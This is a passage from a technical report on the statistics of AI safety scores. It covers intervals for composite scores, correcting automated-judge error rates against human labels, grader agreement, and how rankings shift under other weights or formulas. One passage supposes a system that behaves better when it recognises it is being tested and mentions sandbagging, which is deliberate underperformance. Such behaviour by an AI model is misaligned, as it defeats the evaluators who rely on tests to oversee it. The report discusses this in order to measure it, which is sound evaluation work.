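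| A's lead, with the same cases and the closest possible agreement | 1 | ±3.3 |
| B's lead on authorised actions alone, with separate cases | 26 | ±11.8 |

These margins cover the choice of cases and the variation in a single run of each. They don't account for mistakes by the judge or changes to the formula. By the same test, A's lead on the composite score could easily be chance, but B's lead on authorised actions, the component where the systems differ most, is unlikely to be. That component also supplies 68% of the variance in A's score, so adding cases there would narrow A's interval fastest.

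Longjohn and colleagues warn against comparing two systems by checking whether their intervals overlap, as readers often do. They recommend an interval for the difference between the scores instead. If both scores have the same standard error and are independent, a gap of 2.8 standard errors is significant at the 5% level, but the two 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 standard errors.

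That interval is usually narrower if both systems face the same cases, because a hard case tends to pull both scores down. Miller's method is to subtract one system's result from the other's on every case and compute the standard error of those differences. Longjohn and colleagues express the same gain through the correlation ρ between the two scores:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2ρ√(Var(A)Var(B))

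With a correlation of 0.3, the margin on A's lead falls from 4.5 to 3.8 points. It cannot fall below 3.3 with these pass counts, because the systems would disagree on some cases even if, on each component, the weaker system failed every case that the better one failed. For example, A would still pass 12 refusal cases that B failed, and B would pass 26 authorisation cases that A failed. These disagreements add sampling error, so A's one-point lead is inconclusive however well the tester pairs the cases. At the same pass rates, establishing the lead would take at least 1,100 shared cases per component, or about 2,000 if each system had separate cases.

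Pairing helps more when two systems have similar strengths. Wang gives the example of a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Another model would have to lead it by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, but 2 to 4 points would typically be enough with pairing and an average over many runs. Readers cannot calculate the paired result from two separately published intervals, because these do not show how the two models' results correlate across items. Miller therefore asks evaluators to publish the differences between models, the standard errors of those differences and the correlations. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired calculation to more than two models, which a ranking requires.

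These simple margins can be much too narrow when test cases come in groups. If A's 100 refusal cases were ten rewordings of each of ten requests, and A treated all rewordings of a request alike, the tester would in effect have ten observations, and the margin on that component would be about three times as wide. Miller found a correction of this size for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

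The formula also fails when a component has a perfect result. If A had passed all 100 refusal cases, the formula would give that component a variance of zero, although A's true failure rate could still be about 3%. Testers need an exact method for results near 0 or 100, which are common in safety testing.

### Comparison with a pass mark

Suppose a buyer requires a score of at least 85. A scores 87, but its interval runs from 84.1 to 89.9, so A has not demonstrated that it meets the requirement. A buyer who worries only about scores that are too low could use a one-sided 95% bound, which is slightly more lenient, but A's bound is 84.6, still below 85. Under the three verdicts of Sokolov and colleagues, the results for both A and B are "undecided".

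If A's pass rates stayed the same, about 213 cases per component would bring the lower end of its interval up to 85. The tester should fix the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the lower end reaches 85 gives a borderline system many chances to pass by luck.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, discuss the same problem with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If the concern starts at 25% correct answers, few people would call a result of 24.9% harmless and one of 25.1% risky. The burden of proof is also reversed here, because a developer who wants to show that a system lacks the capability needs the upper end of the interval to lie below the threshold. A small test with a wide interval should therefore count against the developer.

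### Components that share their test cases

The margins for A and B relied on four separate sets of cases. Many makers compute several components from the same cases to save money, so an unlucky draw can affect all of them at once. Sokolov and colleagues studied this with their composite of accuracy, explainability and robustness.

They use a paired bootstrap. From a test set of 300 rows, they draw 300 at random with replacement, so some rows repeat and others are left out. They compute all three components and the composite score on that resample, and repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the composite scores forms the interval. An analyst who assumed the components' errors were independent would draw a separate resample for each component, which removes the correlation between those errors.

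A simulation compared both methods in nine situations with a known true score, using 100 to 800 test rows and repeating each situation 1,000 times. The paired intervals contained the true score in 94.1% to 97.1% of repetitions, close to the intended 95%. Intervals that assumed independence contained it in 80.2% to 99.8%. At 80.2%, the interval misses the true score about four times as often as it should, and at 99.8% it is needlessly wide and leaves too many systems undecided.

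A simple formula explains the pattern. Let R be the width of the correct interval divided by the width under independence, p the number of components and ρ̄ the mean correlation between their errors. If each component contributes equally to the uncertainty:

R² = 1 + (p − 1)ρ̄

B's four components contribute equally to its uncertainty. If they came from the same cases and their errors had a correlation of 0.3, R² would be 1.9 and R about 1.38, so B's margin would grow from 3.4 to about 4.7 points. For unequal contributions, Sokolov and colleagues replace p with an effective number of components, which falls towards 1 as one component dominates. This number is 3.2 for A, because authorised actions supply most of the uncertainty, and the same correlation would increase A's margin from 2.9 to 3.8 points. Even weak correlations matter, since with three components the width is sure to be understated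 by less than 5% only if no correlation exceeds about 0.05.

The correlations can also be negative, which makes an interval that assumes independence too wide. Sokolov and colleagues scored two statistical models that predict credit risk on the German credit data, a standard set of records on loan applicants. Depending on the model and the aggregation rule, assuming independence made the interval up to 3.1% too wide or 1.3% too narrow. The effect was small partly because of how they tested robustness. When they added random noise to one model's inputs, the errors in explainability and robustness had a correlation of about 0.6. When they instead swapped extreme values between applicants, a similar comparison gave about −0.2.

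The effect was larger when the two models' scores were multiplied, as if one model fed into the other. Both scores came from the same 300 rows and had a correlation of 0.71. The combined score was 0.827, with an interval from 0.787 to 0.867. Assuming independence narrowed the interval by 24%, to between 0.796 and 0.857.

The score of 0.808 described earlier came from a simulation of 1,000 episodes in which an agent acts on someone's behalf. About half of the episodes contained a fault. One check determines whether the agent may go ahead before it acts, and another compares the action with what the user authorised afterwards. The checks run separately but use overlapping evidence, and their scores had a correlation of 0.31. Ignoring that correlation would raise the lower end of the uncertainty interval from 0.768 to 0.773, so with a pass mark of 0.77 the result would be "pass" instead of "undecided".

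The coverage simulation is the strongest part of this evidence because the true score was known. The credit data and the simulated agent show that the correction can matter, but neither involved a language model or a fallible judge. A choice of method had a larger effect than any of the corrections. When Sokolov and colleagues used random noise instead of swapped values in the agent study, every composite score they recomputed rose by 1.1 to 3.4 times the full width of its interval.

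For this reason, they propose an uncertainty certificate, a signed and dated file that accompanies a score as a calibration certificate accompanies a measuring instrument. It identifies the model, the software version and the test data. It gives the component results, their covariances, the composite score and its interval, along with the method, random seed and type of disturbance used to produce them. It also gives a recalibration date, 90 days after issue in their example. With the covariances, a reader can recompute the interval under other weights. The fixed date is less useful for a system updated every few weeks, whose certificate should expire when the system is updated.

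Under a minimum rule, when one component is clearly the worst, the interval for the score is the interval for that component. When two or more are nearly tied for worst, neither the bootstrap nor the usual formula is reliable. In one such case, Sokolov and colleagues found that the two methods gave widths that differed by 27%. B's four components are tied at 86, so its maker should publish an interval for each component rather than one for the minimum.

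### Hierarchical models

Bootstrapping works poorly when a component has only a handful of cases, which is common in tests of agents because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. Luettgau and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, recommend hierarchical Bayesian models for such tests and claim that these give stable estimates with fewer than 20 cases per component. The models assume that related components have related results, and pull each component's estimate towards the others, more strongly when the component has less data.

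In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated success rate was 47% on coding (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (interval 83% to 85%). An average over all the answers would be about 78%, because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the two areas, with an interval that spanned both.

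An interval that wide is appropriate if the two areas are a sample from many and the goal is to predict how the model would do in another. A composite score usually has a fixed list of components that its maker chose on purpose, so there is no other area to make predictions about. For such a score, a reader needs the error in the weighted mean, which is far smaller here.

Pulling component scores towards each other can also hide a weakness. A's score of 60 on authorised actions comes from 100 cases, so a sensible model would move it only a little. If it came from ten cases, a model built on the assumption that the four components are similar might move it well towards the 90s. This helps when the components measure the same thing, but authorised actions and refusals measure different things.

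The prior, meaning the assumptions an analyst makes before seeing the data, can have even more influence. Longjohn and colleagues simulated two models on three tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. One model was truly better, but only on the smallest task, where it got 115 answers right and the other got 100. The bootstrap interval for the difference included zero. A hierarchical model correctly ranked the better model first, but its prior counted as much as 4,000 earlier answers per task and already favoured that model. With the same prior, that model would have ranked first even if both had answered equally well. A maker who uses this method should therefore publish the prior and show how the result changes under other priors.

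Luettgau and colleagues also suggest judging that two models perform differently if their intervals do not overlap, and equivalently if the narrower interval lies wholly inside the wider one. The warning about overlap applies to the test for difference, which would miss some real differences. The test for equivalence is riskier for safety. A system tested on very few cases has an interval so wide that it could contain those of much better systems, and a buyer would then take a lack of data as evidence that the systems are equally good.

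### Errors outside every sampling interval

A million cases per component would reduce the margin on A's score to about 0.03 points, but it would not fill gaps such as the missing privacy test. Messing gives the example of a toxicity test that produces precise estimates but omits coded hate speech, so the estimates are incomplete.

Adding test cases does not fix poor validity. If a test of harmful requests mostly measures whether a system recognises certain alarming words, a larger version will only measure that word recognition more precisely.

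A system may also behave differently when it is being tested. Suppose that B recognises test cases and keeps to its authorisation in 86% of them, but in only 70% of real tasks. Every repeat would give a result near 86%, so resampling would never reveal the difference. Luettgau and colleagues list sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, among the conditions whose effect their method can estimate. But the tester would need results both with and without the behaviour, and testing a system that always recognises a test provides only one of these. Records from real use could provide the other, if the tester can get them and the judge can mark them in the same way.

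## Validation studies: calibration samples for automated judges and human graders

A safety test can produce tens of thousands of free-text responses with no answer key. Having people read them all would be too slow and expensive, so most testers use another language model with written instructions as the judge. The score is only as accurate as that model's verdicts, which testers can check with a calibration sample.

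### Correcting the flagged rate

A judge that flags violations can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe responses that it leaves unflagged. The flagged rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

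true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe responses at the same rate.

Suppose a judge flags 8% of responses and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.96. The corrected violation rate is 0.04/0.76, or about 5.3%. Out of 10,000 responses, about 526 would be violations, and the judge would flag 421 of them. It would also flag 379 of the 9,474 safe responses, so nearly half of its flags would be false alarms.

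Errors in the estimated specificity and sensitivity carry over into the corrected rate. If the specificity comes from 100 labelled safe responses, its 95% interval is about 0.90 to 0.98. At a specificity of 0.98, the corrected rate is 7.7%. At 0.90, the judge would wrongly flag 10% of safe responses, which is higher than the percentage of all responses it flagged, so the formula gives a negative rate, which is set to zero. Uncertainty about specificity alone therefore allows any true rate from 0 to about 8%. Sensitivity matters much less here. With 100 labelled violations, its interval would be 0.71 to 0.87, and the corrected rate would range only from 4.8% to 6.0%.

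Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the errors from the test and the calibration sample in one interval. If the judge marks n responses and flags a share p of them, the true rate is θ, and people have labelled m₀ safe responses and m₁ violations, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

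In the example, with 1,000 judged responses and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% margin is about 5.3 points. The labels on safe responses account for about four-fifths of the variance. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a fixed number of labels would assign about five to safe responses for every one to violations, reducing the margin to 4.4 points.

A simulation tested the method with 1,000 test cases and 200 calibration cases. For most true rates, intervals computed from the raw verdicts almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals did so about 95% of the time. A second test used human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The corrected intervals contained the true win rates of six models in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

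A tester could also use the 200 human labels without the judge. In the example, labelling 200 random responses would give a margin of about 3.1 points, which is smaller than the corrected judge's. Lee and colleagues also found that human labels alone did better than all seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, although a judge did better on an easier benchmark.

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels and the judge together. It starts from the rate that people found in a random sample, then adjusts for any difference between that sample and the full test:

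estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (flagged rate in test − flagged rate in sample)

In a refined version called PPI++, the analyst chooses λ to minimize the estimate's variance. Suppose people find violations in 6% of the sample, and the judge flags 9% of the sample but 8% of the full test. The sample probably contains slightly too many violations, so the estimate falls from 6% to 5.6% with the best λ for this example, about 0.43.

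| Method, with 200 human labels and 1,000 judged responses | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, 100 labels of each kind | ±5.3 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, five safe labels per violation | ±4.4 points |
| Human labels alone | ±3.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.5 points |

PPI++ is the best choice here, but it needs a calibration sample that resembles the test. Lee and colleagues show that basic prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the violation rate differs between the two, as can happen when a tester reuses an old sample. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works despite this difference, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

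Other methods relax or extend these assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in its estimation and allows them to vary between kinds of output. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses an imperfect judge to test whether a system's rate of unsafe responses exceeds a pass/fail limit, and tries this on human-labelled responses from the model Alpaca 7B.

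### Error rates on safety tasks

Many validation studies report only how often the judge agrees with human labels, which doesn't separate misses from false alarms. Three recent papers give enough detail to calculate both rates. *SARSteer* (2025) checked a judge on 500 responses from models that take audio input. *DART* (2026) compared a judge with two annotators on 200 cases of possible harm. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), one annotator checked 855 pairs of responses, each pair showing the same agent with and without memory of earlier tasks.

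| Study | Cases | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 98% (95–99%) | 86% (82–90%) |
| *DART* | 200 | 80% (72–87%) | 85% (76–90%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memory | 855 | 95% (88–98%) | 95% (94–97%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 855 | 99% (96–100%) | 83% (80–86%) |

The intervals are based on the counts in each paper or, for *DART*, on the counts implied by its percentages. They reflect only the uncertainty from sampling cases, not annotator errors.

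In all 43 of the judge's false alarms in *SARSteer*, the model refused the request and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of the danger or a legitimate alternative. A score based on this judge would penalise systems for helpful refusals.

The automated judge in *Remembering More, Risking More* overestimated the effect of memory. It flagged 13.3% of the audited responses without memory and 33.6% of those with memory, an increase of 20 points. The rate based on human labels also rose, but by only 11 points, from 9.7% to 20.7%. Almost half of the increase measured by the judge was therefore due to its own errors.

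*UDHRBench* (2026), which tests judges on human-rights violations, found the opposite tendency in three judges, which missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. For one of them, Fanar, misses outnumbered false alarms by about fourteen to one with one prompt and twenty to one with another. Adding examples to the prompt reduced the ratio to about five to one. Another judge's safety filter often blocked it from ruling on the harmful cases, and dropping those cases would bias a score.

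The worst results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four judges with 6,642 human labels of responses that four models gave to attempts to break their safeguards. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. One judge's accuracy on plain harmful requests was 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. These figures do not apply to a whole test, because the researchers labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which left out the many obvious refusals that are easy to judge. The results still matter because a safety score often depends on the difficult cases that remained.

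Accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at identifying explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. It used no human labels, only judges' agreement with themselves and each other, so it could detect unreliable verdicts but not mistakes the judges made consistently.

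Combining judges, as early versions of AILuminate did, does not remove mistakes they share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which the four judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong. A majority vote can also hide how often the judges disagree. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three judges voted on about 280,000 responses and were unanimous on only 22%.

### One calibration sample for several systems

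Applying one set of judge error rates to every system in a ranking can put the systems in the wrong order, because the judge may make more errors on one system's responses than on another's. Suppose the judge from the 8% example had marked all the responses of systems A and B, whose average flagged rates are 13% and 14%. With the same error rates for both, the corrected rates are 11.8% and 13.2%, and A's lead grows from 1 point to 1.3. But if the judge's specificity is 0.96 on A's responses and 0.94 on B's, B's corrected rate is 10.8% and B is ahead. Detecting that difference in specificity would take thousands of labels.

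Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much larger differences between two models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

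Fiedler recommends publishing J for each system, with an interval for the difference. This would have exposed the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference in J included zero. The models were really 0.3 points apart in mathematics, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero. Separate samples are safer for close rankings, but at 200 labels per system, 15 systems would need 3,000.

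### Human graders

Human graders also make mistakes, and the usual check is how often they agree. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Adjusting for chance agreement matters when violations are rare. Suppose two graders each flag 10 of the same 200 responses but have only three flags in common. They agree on 93% of the responses, mostly because both leave so many unflagged. Chance would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is 0.26.

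*DART* reports a kappa of 0.72 between its two annotators and 0.66 between the judge and the annotators' consensus, and cites this as support for using the judge in place of people. The comparison is encouraging, but similar kappas do not mean similar errors, because two people's mistakes may partly cancel out, while a judge with a consistent bias repeats it in every verdict.

Graders can also differ in strictness. If one expert grades companies P and Q and another grades R and S, a gap between the two pairs may only reflect the experts' standards. Shared anchor cases help to distinguish differences between graders from differences between companies. Every grader marks the same few cases without seeing the others' marks, and the organiser compares the results. If one expert gives an anchor case a B and another gives it a D, a similar gap between the companies they graded is weak evidence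 that the companies differ.

The outside labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had to pass a quiz of ten pre-labelled examples, which is a weaker check. A quiz can exclude people who misunderstood the instructions, but a perfect score on ten examples is consistent with an error rate of up to about 26%. The researchers also reviewed 90 assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels, which is better evidence than the quiz.

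Panels such as the Future of Life Institute's combine experts' grades, and an average can conceal disagreement. Suppose five experts all give one company a C, while another company gets two As, two Ds and an F. With an A worth 4 and an F worth 0, both companies average 2.0, even though the experts disagree about whether the second is among the best or the worst. If one expert who gave the second company an A leaves the panel, that company's average falls to 1.5 without any change in its conduct. Readers need the individual grades to see the disagreement and the effect of an expert leaving. Experts may want to remain anonymous, so the organiser could publish the grades under codes that stay the same from year to year.

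### Contents of a calibration disclosure

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions that users of model judges should answer. The *Best Practice* guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, mainly concerns capability tests. It recommends that evaluators check judges against human judgements on a representative sample and keep the judges' logs. Together with the error studies, these sources suggest a minimum standard for safety scores.

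| Item | What the maker should publish |
|---|---|
| How it drew the cases | Whether it sampled at random or chose certain cases, and whether it had used any of them to tune the judge |
| Number of cases | Safe responses and violations, by component, language and tested system |
| Who labelled them | The labellers' expertise, languages and relevant background, and the instructions they followed |
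| Agreement | Kappa and the raw counts from before the labellers discussed their disagreements |
| Error rates | Sensitivity and specificity with intervals, and the scores before and after correction |
| Judge | The exact model version, prompt and settings, and the dates of use |

How the maker selects cases determines which errors it can find. If it labels only flagged responses, it can find false alarms but not misses. If it labels 200 random responses and 5% are violations, it gets about ten violations, too few to estimate sensitivity well. If it adds more flagged responses, it has to weight the results to correct for oversampling them. Testing the judge on cases that were used to improve its prompt will make it look better than it is.

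Sample sizes need to be reported separately for each component and language because a large total can include very small groups. If a developer spreads 1,000 safe responses evenly over four components and five languages, each combination has only 50. If the judge labels 48 of those 50 safe, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity in that combination is 0.87 to 0.99. The interval for the whole sample would be much narrower, but it would not show whether the judge works in a particular language, such as Swahili.

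### When a calibration expires

A calibration describes how one judge performs on certain kinds of response. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that companies may update or withdraw proprietary models without notice, so the same product name can refer to a different judge a month later. The results for Fanar show that even a new prompt can change the balance of errors.

Changes in the tested system matter just as much, even when the judge stays the same. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, using error rates measured on the agent without memory to correct the judge's results for the agent with memory would have given a violation rate of 32%, compared with 20.7% from the human labels.

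A calibration can remain valid when new systems appear. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that a hate-speech judge agreed with human labels on 86.4% of an older set of responses and 87.6% of 900 new ones from nine models. The overall figure could hide changes in each type of error, but the result suggests that some judges remain usable for longer than others, so the maker has to check whether a calibration still holds.

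Sokolov and colleagues' uncertainty certificate builds on an expiring calibration certificate that Anton Sokolov proposed earlier in 2026, but it has no field for a judge's error rates. A version for judges could add one and expire on a fixed date, or earlier if the judge, its prompt or the tested system changes.

Renewing a calibration takes more work when the tested system changes than when the judge does. If the judge changes, the maker can run the new judge on the responses that people have already labelled. If the tested system changes, people have to label new responses, but a small check may be enough to reveal a problem. In the memory example, false alarms rose from 4.5% to 16.5% of safe responses. A maker who labelled 100 new safe responses and recalibrated after ten or more false alarms would very probably have noticed the increase.

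### Disputed labels

Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth and assume that people either agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. Critics can reasonably object that people dispute what counts as harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which annotators' demographics affected how they labeled hate speech, and people familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with those who were not.

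When violations are rare, even a few random labelling mistakes can make an accurate judge look poor. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are violations, the judge classifies every response correctly, and the human labellers make random mistakes on 4% of cases. The labellers would mark 48 of the real violations and 38 safe responses as unsafe. The judge would flag only 48 of these 86, so its sensitivity would appear to be 56% instead of 100%. For rare violations, makers should therefore have at least two people label each case and a third review any disagreement.

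A third labeller cannot settle a dispute about what counts as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts a response as harmful if the model tries to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A tester who counts only usable instructions as harmful would label many of those responses safe, and would calculate different error rates for the same judge. Neither definition is simply wrong, so sensitivity and specificity describe how well a judge applies a particular policy as one group of people understands it.

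Human labels depend on a definition of harm, which limits what a calibration can prove. The judge's raw verdicts are not a better choice, because they also depend on a definition of harm, one that is set by the judge's training and prompt and that readers cannot easily inspect. A maker can publish its labelling policy and recalculate the score using each labeller's verdicts, or each group's. If system A leads under one group's labels and system B leads under another's, the maker should report both results instead of averaging them.

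## Rescoring: how results move when the formula, the components or the version changes

Recalculating a score under each group's labels is a small sensitivity analysis. A full one varies every choice for which the score's maker had a defensible alternative, and measures how far the ranking moves. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment of composite indicators*, proposed this for country indexes because people often doubted the indexes' rankings. The OECD handbook, which all three also worked on, sets out the procedure. The analysis uses data the maker already has, so it takes far less work than running new tests.

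### How a sensitivity analysis works

The handbook's example is the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries on eight indicators, including patents, technology exports and schooling. The analyst treats five choices as uncertain.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Missing data | Estimate the value from a correlated indicator, or enter zero |
| Normalisation | Min-max, standardisation (distance from the mean in standard deviations), or none |
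| Components | Keep all eight, or leave out any one |
| Weights | Experts divide a budget of points, experts compare indicators in pairs, or each country gets the weights that favour it most |
| Aggregation | Arithmetic mean, geometric mean, or a ranking built from pairwise comparisons of countries |

A computer picks one option from each row at random, computes the scores and ranks the countries. It skips incompatible combinations, such as a geometric mean with standardised values, which can be negative. After many repetitions, each country has a distribution of ranks. The analyst varies all the choices at once because they can interact. For example, entering zero for a missing value lowers an arithmetic mean somewhat but reduces a geometric mean to zero.

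The handbook summarises the movement of a whole ranking as the average shift. With M countries:

average shift = (1/M) Σ |reference rank − new rank|

The analyst can then divide the spread in a country's rank among the choices that caused it. The first-order effect of a choice is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst fixed that choice:

first-order effect = Var(E[rank | choice]) / Var(rank)

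The total effect also includes the choice's interactions with other choices. If the total effect is much larger than the choice's effect alone, the choice matters mainly in combination with others.

Changing only the aggregation formula can move a country many places. With equal weights, South Korea ranks 5th under the arithmetic mean, 9th under pairwise comparisons and 16th under the geometric mean. Its patent figure was far above Finland's (779 against 187) but its Internet figure was far below (4.8 against 200.2), and the geometric mean penalises such uneven results. Across all 23 countries, switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean moves a country by an average of 3.0 places, compared with about 7.7 between two random orderings. Finland, the United States, Sweden and Japan fill the top four places under all three rules, so a reader can rely on that group more than on the order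 within it.

The analyst's list of options largely determines how stable a ranking looks. Including far-fetched options makes a sound ranking look fragile, and leaving out a serious alternative makes a fragile ranking look sound. The score's maker should therefore publish the list with the results.

### Redundant components

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) rescored the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six tests of AI capabilities: IFEval (following instructions), BBH and MuSR (reasoning), MATH (mathematics), GPQA (science) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge). Their data cover 4,576 models.

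They wanted to know how many independent things the six scores measure. Their method subtracts each test's mean across the models, then splits the remaining variation into uncorrelated directions. If λᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i, the effective dimensionality is:

ED = 1 / Σ λᵢ²

The ED would be 6 if six directions accounted for equal shares of the variation, and 1 if a single direction accounted for all of it. On this leaderboard, the largest direction accounts for 75.6%, which limits the ED to at most 1.75 (1/0.756²). The actual ED is 1.66, so the six scores behave like fewer than two independent measures.

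BBH and MMLU-Pro overlap most, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changes the ED by less than 0.02, but the leading model drops to fourth. Nine of the top ten models stay in the top ten. Further down, 1,477 models move by more than 100 places, although only about 3% of all pairs of models change order.

Removing a redundant test can change the leader because that test still had a sixth of the weight. When BBH and MMLU-Pro are both included, the skill they share gets a third of the weight. With one removed, it gets a fifth, and each of the other four tests rises from 17% to 20%. Models that did especially well on the shared skill then fall relative to the others.

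Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 sets of random weights. When every combination of weights was equally likely, the leader changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. Many of those combinations are lopsided. The largest of the six weights averages 41%, which few makers would choose without a specific reason. Sha and Zhao also tried weights closer to equal and more extreme ones. The left-hand column below is derived from the distributions they used.

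| Standard deviation of each weight around its average of 17% | Draws in which the leader changed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 12% |
| 7 points | 19% |
| 14 points | 38% |
| 29 points | 63% |

The 38% is therefore not the probability that the wrong model is in first place. For a maker who considers roughly equal weights reasonable, 12% or 19% is more relevant. Those figures are still high for a leaderboard whose readers mostly look at the top, and a small change in weights can be enough to reverse a ranking, as when systems A and B swap places at a weight of 27.8%. The leader under equal weights ranked only 441st on MATH, and a buyer who needs mathematics would learn this only from the component results.

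Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of tests affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. Their evidence does not quite establish this, because they measure the two effects differently. For subsets of tests, they report agreement across the whole ranking, where the best set of four tests reverses about 3% of pairs and the worst about 12%. For weights, they report how often the leader changes. The two choices also overlap, since leaving out a test is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

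Redundancy depends on which models the analyst includes. Among 188 well-known models, MATH and MuSR had a correlation of −0.64, while across all 4,576 it was about +0.5, partly because the full list covers a wider range of sizes and larger models tend to do better on both. This matters for a composite score. If two standardised tests have a correlation of ρ, their equal-weight average has this correlation with each of them:

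√((1 + ρ)/2)

When two standardized test scores are averaged with equal weights, the average correlates equally with each test. No other positive weights can raise the lower of the two correlations above this value. For the full list of models, where the correlation between the tests (ρ) is 0.5, the value is 0.87, so the average is a fair summary of both tests. For the well-known models, where ρ is −0.64, the value is only 0.42, so the average is a poor summary of either test.

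Effective dimensionality has other limits as a diagnostic:

- It responds to spread as well as correlation. Two uncorrelated tests with variances of 9 and 1 have an ED of 1.22, even though neither repeats the other.
- It tends to be too high for pass-or-fail data. In simulations, it exceeded the true number of dimensions by a factor of 1.5 to 8. The coding test BigCodeBench has an ED of 29, but only about eight of its directions stand out from shuffled data, and only two or three reappear when the researchers split the models in half.
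- It varies with the strength of the models. On the leaderboard, it was 2.65 among the weakest, 1.40 among fairly strong ones and 2.52 among the strongest.

For these reasons, Sha and Zhao present it as a screening tool. Their paper is a preprint, and several of its references have placeholder identifiers, so the figures are worth checking independently.

A maker of safety scores should be especially careful about removing a component because it seems redundant. If scores for refusals and authorised actions had risen and fallen together in every system tested so far, dropping one would hardly change the ranking. But the next system could be strong on refusals and weak on authorised actions, as system A is. The maker could instead reduce the combined weight of overlapping components and still test and publish each one.

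### Publishing a range of ranks

Few ratings publish how their rankings change under other methods. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) does, though it rates countries rather than AI systems. It scores 135 countries and jurisdictions on 38 indicators of how well they govern AI. Government policy has a weight of 60%, civil society engagement 10% and enabling conditions, such as the rule of law, 30%. A penalty then reduces the score by up to 10% if the government itself uses AI in ways that are unacceptable under the index's criteria.

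Before publication, a statistical audit recomputed the ranking in 47 ways. Of these, 42 came from combining seven normalisation methods, three sets of weights and two kinds of mean, and the other five were based only on order. The audit used an adapted version of the COIN Tool, which the Joint Research Centre built to implement many of the handbook's recommendations.

Changing the normalisation method while keeping an arithmetic mean had little effect. Changing the weights had a larger effect, especially when the audit weighted all three parts equally, and keeping only the order of the countries had a larger effect still. The geometric mean was among the most disruptive choices, particularly with equal weights. Many countries score zero on some indicators because their AI policies are new, and these zeros sharply lower a geometric mean.

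The audit used a softened geometric mean, which adds 50 to each component score before combining them and subtracts 50 from the result. With the index's weights, a country scoring 80 on policy, 0 on civil society and 40 on enabling conditions would have an arithmetic mean of 60, a softened geometric mean of about 56 and an ordinary geometric mean of 0.

The index publishes a range of ranks for every country. These are some of them:

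| Country | Published rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 5 | 5–13 |
| Switzerland | 19 | 7–19 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |
| South Sudan | 135 | 135 |

The official method gives the Netherlands the best rank in its range and Switzerland the worst in its own, so a different method could bring them much closer together. Switzerland might still never overtake the Netherlands, even though their ranges overlap, because both could rise or fall together under the same variant. To settle that, a reader would need the share of variants in which each country ranks higher.

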